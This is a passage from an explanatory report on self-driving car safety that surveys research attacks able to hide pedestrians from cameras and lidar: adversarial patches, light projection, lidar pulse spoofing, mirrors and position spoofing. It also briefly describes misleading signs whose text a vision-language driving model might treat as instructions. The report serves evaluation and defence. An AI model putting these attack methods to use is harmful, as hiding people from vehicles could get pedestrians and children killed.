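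National rates are a rough guide because they include freeways, where few people walk. The human rate is probably higher on city streets, which would reduce the distance required. But even if that rate were five times the national average, the fleet would need to drive nearly 10 billion miles without killing a child.

Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, about 200 million miles a year, it would reach 1.3 billion miles in about five years and 48 billion in about 240. The company reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, which would cut the 240 years to around 50. Any death would raise the mileage needed, and a single pedestrian death would raise the 1.3 billion miles to 2.1 billion.

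These distances are also valid only if the cars stay the same, but Waymo constantly updates their software. By the time a fleet had driven 48 billion miles, it would have driven most of them with software no longer in use.

Injury data partly avoid this problem because injuries are much more common than deaths. If Waymo's cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians, they probably kill fewer too, especially if they tend to hit people at lower speeds. This inference could be wrong if the few remaining crashes are unusually severe, as when the Cruise car dragged the woman it had hit.

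### No breakdown by age

The same approach could work for children, but Waymo's published comparison gives results by city, severity and type of crash, not by the age of the person hurt. The IIHS study's published results don't separate children either. The reduction for children could therefore be much smaller than 93%, which would be consistent with the finding that detectors miss them more often.

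The Santa Monica crash should be among Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, since it happened within the period and area covered. One child injured in 271 million miles is compatible with a true rate between one per 49 million miles and one per 11 billion miles.

Even so, the existing mileage might be enough to answer the question for injuries. Suppose a tenth of the pedestrians injured by human drivers are children. Average drivers would then have injured about nine children over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. If the girl in Santa Monica was the only child among the seven pedestrians Waymo's cars injured, the reduction for children would be statistically clear, because one crash is compatible with an average of at most 5.6, which is below nine. If four of the seven were children, the average could be as high as 10.2, and we could not say that Waymo's cars were any safer for children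 than human drivers. Waymo could show which case is closer by publishing the seven ages alongside comparable figures for human drivers, broken down by the pedestrians' ages.

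## Laboratory attacks on cameras and image recognition

An attacker may be able to make a car miss a pedestrian without touching the car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) distinguishes attacks that alter the scene in front of a camera, attacks that shine light into it, and attacks that alter its lens. Researchers usually test these attacks by filming an altered object and running a detector on the images, without a car that decides whether to brake. The results therefore mostly show that the attacks can fool a detector, and do not establish whether they work on commercial cars. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and listed limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

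### Why small designed changes work

A digital image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and a detector is a formula that turns the list into boxes and confidence scores. During training, software calculates how a small change in each of the formula's internal values, called weights, would affect the detector's errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation to adjust the image instead, keeping the weights fixed, until the detector makes a mistake. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

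Tiny changes work because their effects add up. An image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 color values. Suppose changing any one of them by a single brightness step changes a pedestrian's confidence score by one millionth. If an attacker changes every value in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.92, enough for the detector to miss almost any pedestrian. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.001. Real detectors don't respond this evenly, but the example shows why a designed change can succeed where random noise of the same strength has almost no effect.

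Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) point out in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that test sets don't usually contain images designed to mislead the model. A detector's miss rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against someone searching for its mistakes.

Calculating the pattern requires a model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and black-box if not. Black-box attackers often design the pattern on a stand-in model. The pattern sometimes fools the target too, because models trained for the same task can share weaknesses.

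### Designing for a changing view

On a computer, an attacker can set every pixel. On a street, the attacker can change only part of the scene, and an approaching camera sees that part from different distances and angles and in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, note that standard adversarial examples often stop working after even minor changes of this kind. Their solution, "expectation over transformation", is to design for the average over many views. For an attack that hides a person, the calculation looks like this:

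best pattern = arg min over δ of E[C(t(x, δ))], with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the scene, δ is the pattern, and T is the range of distances, angles and lighting that the attacker expects. t is one combination from that range, C is the detector's confidence that the person is there, and E is the average, or expectation. The attacker chooses the pattern that minimizes the detector's average confidence.

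Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's confidence that a person is present to 0.05 from one position but leaves it at 0.9 from nine others, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.3 from all ten. The first pattern gives the lowest single score, but its average is 0.82. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the first pattern hides the person from one position and the second from all ten. A car passes through many positions as it approaches a pedestrian, so the second pattern is far more dangerous.

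Athalye and colleagues used a version of this method to make an image classifier, whose weights they knew, give objects a wrong label of their choosing. They 3D-printed a model turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, a turtle in two, and something else in 16. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended label, in only 59 of 100 photos.

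Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change an object more to work across a wider range of viewing conditions. Patterns that work on a street are therefore often plainly visible to people, even if nobody recognises them as an attack.

### The altered stop signs

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested it on a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of US sign. The classifier identified the sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away, although in two of them its confidence in that label was less than 10 percentage points higher than its confidence in "stop". When the team filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the stickers worked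 in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers worked on a second classifier from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

These results don't show that a car would ignore the sign. A car needs a detector to find the sign in a street scene before classifying it, but the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the first classifier chose the intended wrong label only 70% of the time on average, though it was still wrong 90% of the time. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

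A car's map may also include the sign. Zhang and colleagues list a lack of map data as one condition for such an attack to make a car break a traffic rule. Even if a car drives past a stop sign, it can still detect people on the crossing and brake for them.

### Hiding a person

People are harder to hide than stop signs, because they differ in build, clothing and posture. Thys and colleagues designed a printed patch for a person to hold in front of the body. They knew the weights of their target, the detector YOLOv2, and tested the patch by inserting it digitally into still photographs. Of the people YOLOv2 detected without a patch, it still detected 26% with the patch and 87% with a patch of random noise in the same place, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

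Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. It seemed to work well when held in the right position, but the team did not measure how often it worked. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. The team had surveillance cameras in mind, so the test involved no cars.

To endanger a pedestrian with the patch, an attacker would need the victim to wear it willingly or would have to get the pattern onto their clothes. Thys and colleagues suggest that a printed T-shirt might eventually work. Clothing that accidentally interferes with detection may be a more realistic concern. In the IIHS night tests, two cars never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips.

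Attackers can also use patterns that nobody has to wear. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes printed posters that resemble the road surface and are meant to make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. This type of attack, called an appearing attack, could make a car brake unnecessarily.

### Counting the people who disappear

Most studies of patches measure success by how far average precision falls. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that this measure can overstate or understate an attack's success.

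Average precision usually relies on the 50% overlap rule of the image benchmarks. If a patch causes the detector to draw one small box around someone's head and another around the legs, neither box overlaps enough, so the person counts as missed and the boxes count as two false alarms. The car would still receive two obstacles in roughly the right place and would probably brake.

Average precision can also stay high when a detector misses someone completely. A detector that marks nine of ten pedestrians perfectly and gives no false alarms scores about 90%, even if the tenth person is directly in front of the car.

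Cao and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure. They count a person as hidden only if none of the detector's boxes overlaps that person at all, and an attack on an image as successful if it hides at least one person. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Against Faster R-CNN, one earlier patch reduced average precision to 53% and hid somebody in 26% of images, while another reduced it only to 63% but hid somebody in 45%.

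The team then designed its own patch to score well on the new measure. The attacker in these tests knew the weights of one stand-in detector but not those of the targets. On images from seven driving datasets, the patch hid at least one person in 54% of images on average, and the rate ranged from 45% to 66% depending on the stand-in. In a similar comparison, the rate for a random-noise patch was 16% to 23%. Against three newer detectors, including YOLO11, the designed patch succeeded in 34% to 52% of images.

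The researchers put the patch on every person in each image, and these percentages are the share of images in which it hid at least one person, not the share of all pedestrians it hid. If a patch had an independent 10% chance of hiding each person, it would succeed in 65% of images containing ten people. The measure also gives equal weight to someone far away on the pavement and someone about to step in front of the car.

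In another respect, the measure may be too lenient on the detector, because Cao and colleagues assume that even a partial box would make a car slow down or stop. Uber's car in Tempe detected the woman and still hit her, partly because its software kept changing her label. Broken or shifting boxes could cause a similar failure.

### A patch and a moving car

Cao and colleagues also tested a printed patch outdoors. A person stood still with the patch on their chest while a phone filmed from inside a car approaching at about 7 km/h. When the person held blank paper instead, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, detected them with confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed them for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, over roughly the last 4 m. Three patches from earlier studies, including the one by Thys and colleagues, caused misses lasting only 5 to 12 frames.

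The longest gap in detection is a better measure of danger than the share of frames missed, because tracking can bridge short gaps. The distance at which the gap occurs matters as much as its length. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the first section, a car at 7 km/h needs about 1.2 m to stop, so a gap over the last 4 m could prevent it from braking at all. At 25 mph, the car has to start reacting 14.5 m away. Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they thought successful attacks from farther away were unlikely to cause much danger. That is reasonable at 7 km/h, but at ordinary city speeds the car has to detect a pedestrian from farther away to stop in time.

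The study doesn't report whether YOLOv4-tiny was also the stand-in model for this test. If it was, the result provides little evidence about how the attack would affect a car whose detector the attacker has never seen.

### Attacks with light

An attacker can project light onto a sign for a single car and leave no trace, whereas a sticker affects every passing car and may be noticed. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a designed image onto a stop sign shortly before sunset while a car approached at 10 to 15 km/h. Two sign classifiers misread the sign in every frame, and two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The researchers knew the weights of all four models. They also found that images designed for open models could fool Google's commercial image-recognition service in up to 100% of cases.

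Daylight is a serious obstacle to projection attacks. In indoor tests, their success rate fell as the room became brighter, and the decline was clear for every model at 600 lux, the brightest setting. Lovisotto and colleagues put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux, 30 times brighter, so the attack is better suited to dusk and night.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, tested an attack that uses near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors can detect. They report high success rates on two traffic signs and 12 models at distances up to 20 m, without using the models' weights. The attack works only at dawn or at night, and only on cameras without a filter that blocks infrared. An attacker would therefore need to know whether the car's cameras have this filter.

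Lasers can distort an image inside the camera. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering beam can colour only some rows. Zhang and colleagues describe a laser attack that makes a detector misread a traffic light, and they rate its effect as consistent from frame to frame. The immediate result would be a car running a red light, which would endanger people on the crossing but not hide them from the car.

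Flashing emergency lights can cause detection failures even when nobody intends an attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) fitted such lights to a car, filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. They had not tuned the lights to any model. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that they saw a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it repeatedly fell below 0.4 in three of them, and in one frame it was 0.03. The effect was strongest in the dark.

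Tracking did not make up for the lost detections. In one test, the detectors' confidence rose and fell with the flashing light about 1.3 times a second, so each cycle lasted about three quarters of a second. A dip half that long would cover several frames.

Feldman and colleagues began this work after 16 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles. They didn't have Tesla's own detector, so they can't say whether flashing lights caused those crashes. NHTSA told them it was aware of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. They tested the detection of cars, not people, but they warn that the lights can also make a system miss nearby objects. Those could include the police officers and paramedics who often work on foot beside these vehicles at night. Tests with a dummy standing next to the lights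 would show how serious this risk is.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and sound can make these sensors register movement that isn't happening. The camera then corrects for that movement and distorts a sharp image. Zhang and colleagues describe how the distorted image leads the detector to register objects that aren't there, which reach the planner if the car gives its camera more weight than its other sensors. They rate the attacker's control over the error as only moderate, so hiding one chosen pedestrian this way would be difficult.

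Electromagnetic interference from a strong radio signal can disrupt a sensor's electronics and alter its readings. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks on lidar and on the motion sensors a vehicle uses to track its own movement, but their table of 34 kinds of attack has no entry for electromagnetic interference with cameras. Camera circuits could pick up interference too, but a successful attack on a different sensor isn't evidence that a camera would miss a pedestrian.

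### Signs that a driving model can read

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Such a model can read a temporary notice about a closed lane, which an ordinary detector would treat as just another object. But because the model can read, the words on a false sign can also mislead it, so an attacker doesn't need a pattern based on the model's weights.

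A model that detects every pedestrian correctly could still choose a bad action if it treats the text on a misleading sign as an instruction. A test that only counts undetected pedestrians would miss this failure, so researchers need to compare the actions the model chooses with and without the sign. They also need to check whether a separate safety layer would reject the bad action.

Zhang and colleagues exclude vision-language and end-to-end driving systems from their survey, so their conclusions about which attacks are likely to affect a car's behaviour may not apply to these systems. The success rates of patches on ordinary detectors are also weak evidence of how well patches would work on these systems.

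### Few tests with both a pedestrian and a moving car

The main experiments differ in what the attacker knew, what the target was and whether anything moved:

| Experiment | Target | Did the attacker know the model? | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Stop sign | Yes | Car at up to 20 mph |
| Printed patch (Thys and colleagues) | People | Yes | None in the measured test |
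| Patch on driving images (Cao and colleagues) | Pedestrians | Only a stand-in | None |
| Patch outdoors (Cao and colleagues) | One person standing still | Not stated | Car at about 7 km/h |
| Projected image (Lovisotto and colleagues) | Stop sign | Yes | Car at 10 to 15 km/h |
| Infrared display (Kühr and colleagues) | Two traffic signs | No | Various distances up to 20 m |
| Emergency lights (Feldman and colleagues) | Car | Not needed | None in the test of light levels |

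Only one of these experiments used both a real person and a moving car, and the car went little faster than a jogger. None of them tested a walking person. According to Zhang and colleagues, patches are hard to use when both the car and the target are moving, because the view keeps changing while the pattern stays the same. Designing a patch to work from many views makes such an attack possible but still difficult.

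None of these studies reports results for children separately. A child's body has less room for a patch, which should make the attack harder. But detectors already miss children more often than adults, so a weaker pattern might be enough to push a child's detection score below the threshold.

To cause a collision, a patch has to hide the person in nearly every frame. Zhang and colleagues add that the car must also rely on cameras alone. A printed pattern that prevents detection by camera doesn't change the shape of the body behind it, so a lidar should still receive reflections from the person. To hide someone from a car with several kinds of sensor, an attacker would have to defeat the other sensors as well, or make the car give the camera's data priority over theirs.

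## Attacks on lidar, radar and combined sensors

An attacker can hide a person from a lidar by aiming false laser light at the sensor. This is a form of spoofing, which means sending a sensor false signals that it processes as real. Radar is vulnerable to similar attacks, and some researchers have tried to deceive several sensors together.

### How false light changes a lidar scan

A lidar converts each pulse's return time into a distance:

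distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2

Each nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance, so a pulse takes about 133 nanoseconds to reach a child 20 m away and return. If a stronger false pulse reaches the lidar 67 nanoseconds after the real pulse is sent, the lidar may record a point at 10 m, where there is nothing, and lose the real point at 20 m.

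An injection attack arranges false points in the shape of an object, such as a wall or a car, while a removal attack only has to destroy the shape of a real object. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a removal method in which a rapid stream of false pulses overwhelms the real reflections and leaves little but random noise. A child's body still reflects the lidar's light, but the detector receives scattered points instead of a child-shaped cluster.

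Injecting a fake object into the sensor data can make a car brake hard without need, which mainly endangers people in the car and in vehicles behind it. Removing a real object is the greater threat to pedestrians, because the car may not brake for someone in its path.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of each pulse slightly. An attacker has to know this timing to inject a convincing false object, because an error of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 m. Random timing is therefore a strong defence against injection, but it does much less against attacks that hide real objects, since an attacker who only wants to create noise doesn't need accurate timing.

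Pulse fingerprinting helps against both. The lidar appears to send pulses in pairs, vary the interval within each pair, and accept a return only if the interval matches. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this protection on stationary lidars. Against two lidar models with fingerprinting, an earlier removal method erased at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area.

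The protection is partial because a false pulse sometimes matches the expected interval by chance, and a faster stream of pulses produces more matches. Sato and colleagues developed a faster method that erased 96% of the points on one of the two models and all of them on the other. A third model with fingerprinting failed even against the earlier method, probably because it accepts a wider range of intervals.

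Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match but would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

### Hiding a person from a car at 60 km/h

Before this study, nobody had shown removal against a lidar approaching at more than about 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues mounted lidars on the roof of an ordinary car, and a human driver drove it along a private road at 10 to 60 km/h. A person stood still 2 m to the side of the lane. The attack came from the roadside and began when the car was about 110 m away. In separate tests, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small experimental vehicle. The tests are easy to confuse:

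| Attack | Who drove | Top speed | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, recent lidar | Human | 60 km/h | Person beside the lane | Hidden at least 96% of the time from 70 m to 20 m |
| Removal, lidar with fingerprinting | Human | 60 km/h | Person beside the lane | Hidden 87% of the time at 30–40 m and 50% at 20–30 m |
| Injection, older lidar | Human | 60 km/h | False wall | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
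| Removal, older lidar | Autoware | 5 km/h | Inflatable model of an SUV | Vehicle drove into the model |
| Injection, older lidar | Autoware | 15 km/h | False wall | Vehicle stopped |

The 96% figure is strong evidence that the attack can hide a person from a lidar detector, because the same detector found the person every time between 20 and 40 m without the attack.

Sato and colleagues ended their tests at 20 m because that is the braking distance at 60 km/h, but that distance leaves out reaction time. With the values assumed in the first section, a car at 60 km/h needs about 28 m to stop. If it first detected someone in its path at 20 m, it would still be going about 38 km/h (24 mph) when it reached them.

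The result is less clear at ordinary city speeds. A car at 40 km/h (25 mph) can start braking as late as 14.5 m from a pedestrian and still stop in time. In runs at that speed, the attack hid the person only 76% of the time between 10 and 20 m. At ten scans per second, the car would cover those 10 m in about nine scans and detect the person in roughly two of them. Whether it then braked would depend on its tracking software, which this test did not include.

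For the lidar with fingerprinting, the 50% success rate at 20 to 30 m is no evidence that the attack had any effect, because the detector missed the person 51% of the time at that distance without an attack. At 30 to 40 m, the attack raised the miss rate from 47% to 87%. Sato and colleagues say the attack often failed to start because their equipment did not pick up the lidar's light in every scan, and they expect better equipment to solve this.

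Only the Autoware tests involved a complete driving system, and the hidden object in those tests was the size of a car. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of the object. Nobody has shown this attack causing driving software to hit a human-sized dummy at 60 km/h, but the two sets of tests together make that plausible for a car that relies on lidar alone. Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar in automated cars before publishing. They acknowledge that operators such as Waymo may have their own protections.

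### ATLAS and current lidar detectors

Sato and colleagues used a few detectors, some of them old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine, including several of the best recent research models. They altered lidar recordings published by Waymo to imitate both kinds of attack, using the removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured. They hid or added only vehicles.

The nine detectors missed 94% to 100% of the hidden vehicles when the simulated attack removed every point in the targeted area, and 50% to 77% when it removed 90% of the points. The detectors that do best on ordinary benchmarks were better at detecting vehicles from the remaining points.

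Injection attacks produced the opposite ranking. In the hardest setting, a false parked vehicle fooled the weakest detectors about a third of the time and two of the strongest at least half the time. The team attributes this to developers often training detectors on scans into which they have pasted vehicles from other recordings. A detector trained this way may learn to accept objects that don't fit their surroundings, like those an injection attack creates. A carmaker that chose its detector by benchmark score alone could therefore make false braking more likely.

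Some of the detectors combine several successive scans, which should help when an object suddenly vanishes. In one setting, a detector that uses four scans missed about 47% of the targets after one corrupted scan and about 90% after four. Its miss rate fell to about 15% after one clean scan, even though the other three were still corrupted, so these detectors evidently give most weight to the latest scan. An attacker therefore has to keep the attack going almost continuously, and the gaps that Sato and colleagues saw at close range could be enough for the car to detect the person.

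The success rates in *ATLAS* probably overstate the danger. They cover only scans in which the simulated attack fired, and a vehicle counts as hidden unless a detector's box overlaps it by at least 70%. As in the older studies of printed patches, a car would probably still brake for a less accurate box.

### Mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a lidar with a mirror, without emitting any light. The mirror deflects the lidar's pulses, but the lidar calculates positions as if every pulse travelled in a straight line. If a pulse travels 5 m to the mirror and another 7 m to a wall, then returns the same way, the lidar records an object 12 m away, behind the mirror. If the mirror directs the pulses towards the ground or the sky, whatever stands behind the mirror disappears from the scan.

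Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to hide a 50 cm traffic cone from the lidar of a stationary car 4 m away. This worked at all four mirror angles they tried, and the driving software, Autoware, mapped the cone's location as free space. They let the software drive only in the tests with false obstacles. At 8 km/h, the car stopped for a nonexistent vehicle that its detector had reported with up to 74% confidence.

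Random timing and fingerprinting are unlikely to help against this attack, because the returning pulses are the lidar's own. But the attack is a limited way to endanger a pedestrian. The mirror has to stay between the car and the person, so someone who walks into the road soon comes out from behind it. A camera may also detect the mirror or its frame. The cone was less than half the height of the 1.1 m child in the earlier example, and nobody in the study tried to hide a person.

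### Misleading a car about its own position

Many self-driving systems find their position by matching the lidar scan to a map, and false or missing points can spoil the match. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked a wheeled robot outdoors and measured the error in its estimated position with three widely used matching programs. Removing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 m, and injecting false ones caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 m. A car on a local road needs to drift only about 0.3 m to touch the lane line.

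The effect depended heavily on location. In simulations, two of the three programs stayed within half a metre on average except in the most vulnerable places, typically open areas where the useful landmarks all lie in one direction. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), by the same group, reports a version that also works in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed.

The robot had no other way to find its position. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note in their survey of sensor attacks that self-driving cars rely heavily on combining several sensors to locate themselves, because they need to know which lane they are in. Nagata and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors as a defence.

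A car with a position error can still detect pedestrians, because it measures their distance from itself and not from the map. But the error could steer the car towards the pavement, and it misplaces everything the car takes from the map. Uber's software in Tempe allowed for pedestrians crossing only at crosswalks. With a 4 m error, software of that kind would place the crosswalk 4 m from its true position.

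### Radar and electromagnetic interference

Radar detects objects from the echoes of its own radio signal, so an attacker who transmits an imitation echo can make a false object appear, or change the apparent distance or speed of a real one. Khan, Islam and Hasan write that such attacks can also cause a car to miss obstacles. The danger to pedestrians would probably be greatest in fog and heavy rain, when a car may rely mostly on radar.

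Strong electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar's electronics without any laser light. According to *ATLAS*, interference in a study called PhantomLidar added 16,000 false points to a scan, compared with 140 in an early laser attack and 4,200 in a later one. These figures concern adding objects and don't by themselves show that an attacker could erase a chosen person from the scan.

### Why a second sensor should help

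An attack on the lidar leaves the camera working. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames and a lidar in 10%, and their errors are independent. If the car responds to anything that either sensor detects, it misses the pedestrian in 2% of frames. If a removal attack raises the lidar's miss rate to 96%, the car misses the pedestrian in about 19% of frames, compared with 96% if it used the lidar alone.

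The attack in effect leaves the car relying on its camera alone. This is a serious loss at night, when the camera detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed most children.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If it responds only to objects that both sensors detect, the same attack makes it miss the pedestrian in 97% of frames, slightly more than with lidar alone. Some real designs work similarly. The method by Ma and colleagues, for example, discards camera detections without a matching lidar box, so an attacker who erased a child from the lidar scan would also erase the child from the combined result.

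LoGoNet, the only detector in *ATLAS* that combines camera and lidar, has a similar weakness. It missed every hidden vehicle when the attack removed all the points, and 68% of them when the attack removed 90% of the points, which was little better than the lidar-only detectors that use a single scan. LoGoNet uses the camera to add detail to what the lidar has measured and doesn't check whether the two agree, so the camera helps little once the lidar's points are gone.

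A car that responds to either sensor is also vulnerable, because an attacker needs to deceive only one of them to make it brake for nothing. Yahia and colleagues point out that healthy sensors often disagree, so a check for disagreement can't reliably identify an attack. In the dark, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects easily, and a car that discounted every such detection would be more dangerous. Slowing down until the sensors agree is safer than choosing one of them, although frequent false alarms would make the car impractical.

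A second lidar may add less protection than a camera. Sato and colleagues say that lidars on the same car usually cover different areas to avoid interfering with one another, so a pedestrian may be in view of only one. They also argue that combining different sensors is "far from being sufficient as a defense", but none of their tests included a camera, so their results don't show how much one would have helped.

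### Deceiving camera and lidar together

Few researchers have attacked combined sensors. One approach is to build an object whose shape and surface mislead both camera and lidar. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports that a single plausible 3D object can degrade both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe an earlier study whose objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once. Such objects challenge the case for using several sensors more directly than any attack on lidar alone, because the sensors' errors are no longer independent.

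Another approach, the frustum attack, works because cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. The attacker adds false lidar points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. The camera detects an object in that direction, so its data seem consistent with the lidar's, and the car places the object too near or too far away.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to make a camera and lidar report the same nonexistent object. They inserted matching false images and lidar points into 400 recorded street scenes, and the detector detected 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. The test was entirely digital and assumed that an attacker could deceive both sensors perfectly, in the same place and within a fraction of a second, which nobody has demonstrated on a road. The false pedestrians were also copies of real ones, so the 83%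 may largely reflect how often the detector finds ordinary pedestrians. A car that detects a false pedestrian brakes unnecessarily, which is a different danger from failing to brake for a real one.

### Tests with pedestrians and children

Of the removal experiments described here, only those by Sato and colleagues hid a real person from the detector. That person stood still beside the lane, the car had a human driver, and the detector used lidar alone. None of these experiments combined a pedestrian in the car's path, a working camera and software controlling the brakes.

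None of them used a child or a child-sized dummy either. A child might be easier to hide, because a smaller body returns fewer points. Sato and colleagues estimate that an attack has to remove at least 95% of a person's points to fool the detector completely. If an adult returns 100 points at some distance, removing 95% leaves five. A child who returns 40 would be left with two, and a detector might miss the child even if several more points remained. Repeating the roadside test with a child dummy would settle the question for a given lidar and detector, if the researchers also reported how often the detector missed the dummy with no attack.

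## Attacks tested on commercial cars and complete driving systems

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far only on a detector. In a car, tracking, a second sensor or the carmaker's own detector could stop these attacks from changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system. Researchers therefore need real cars or complete driving software to find out whether an attack changes how a car drives.

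### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published methods for hiding traffic signs. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they tested. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used each method to design patterns on two public detectors, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

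| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The team drove past each altered sign three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers, which tested the patterns on research models, reported an average of 51.6%.

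The successes behind the 6.67% average all came from Car 2. Someone with the right pattern could reliably hide a stop sign from it, but nothing the team tried worked on the other three cars. The success rates in the original papers were a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest reported rate on unfamiliar models, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while the two methods that fooled Car 2 had reported rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%.

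Three runs can't rule out an attack that works more than half the time, but the 84 failed runs together show that these patterns rarely carry over to commercial cars. An attack counted as a success if the car did not show the driver the sign when it should have. The team did not measure whether any car braked, and did not try to hide a person.

### Cars that remember signs

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which the team discovered during the tests. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars treated the sign as current until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds after it is last detected.

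This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability p. If a single detection is enough to store the sign, a hiding attack must succeed at every chance, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once:

probability that hiding succeeds = pⁿ

probability that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

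If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has only a 12% probability of working at all 20. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so even a 10% success rate at each chance gives it an 88% probability of succeeding overall. Twenty chances is plausible because a car at 25 mph covers the last 30 m to a sign in 2.7 seconds, which requires one chance every 0.13 seconds.

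Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the three hiding methods with a more detailed version of these formulas, which uses a separate success rate for each stretch of road. Even when the attacker knew the detector's weights, the success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. The first method hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 m. A car with sign memory would almost certainly detect the sign in that closer stretch. An appearing attack from one of the same papers reached 88% by the new measure.

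Both formulas assume that the chances are independent, but consecutive looks at the same sign in the same light are not. If every chance had the same outcome, there would in effect be only one chance, and in the example the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The results on Car 2 suggest either strong dependence or a success rate close to 100% at each chance, because with 20 independent chances and p = 0.9, the probability of hiding the sign in all six successful runs would be about three in a million.

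Memory also can't explain why some cars resisted the attacks and one didn't. Car 1, the only car without memory, resisted all six patterns, while Car 2 had memory and still missed the stop sign. Differences between the carmakers' detectors probably matter more.

For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, which gave each car about five times as long to detect the sign as it would have had at 25 mph. By the team's formula, a sign is easier to hide when a car has fewer chances to detect it, so the attacks might do somewhat better than 6.67% at normal speeds.

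### Would memory protect a pedestrian?

A car can't store a pedestrian's position and rely on it until it has driven past, as it could with a sign, because the pedestrian may move. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s could be 84 m away after a minute, and a child running at 3 m/s can cross a typical traffic lane in little more than a second.

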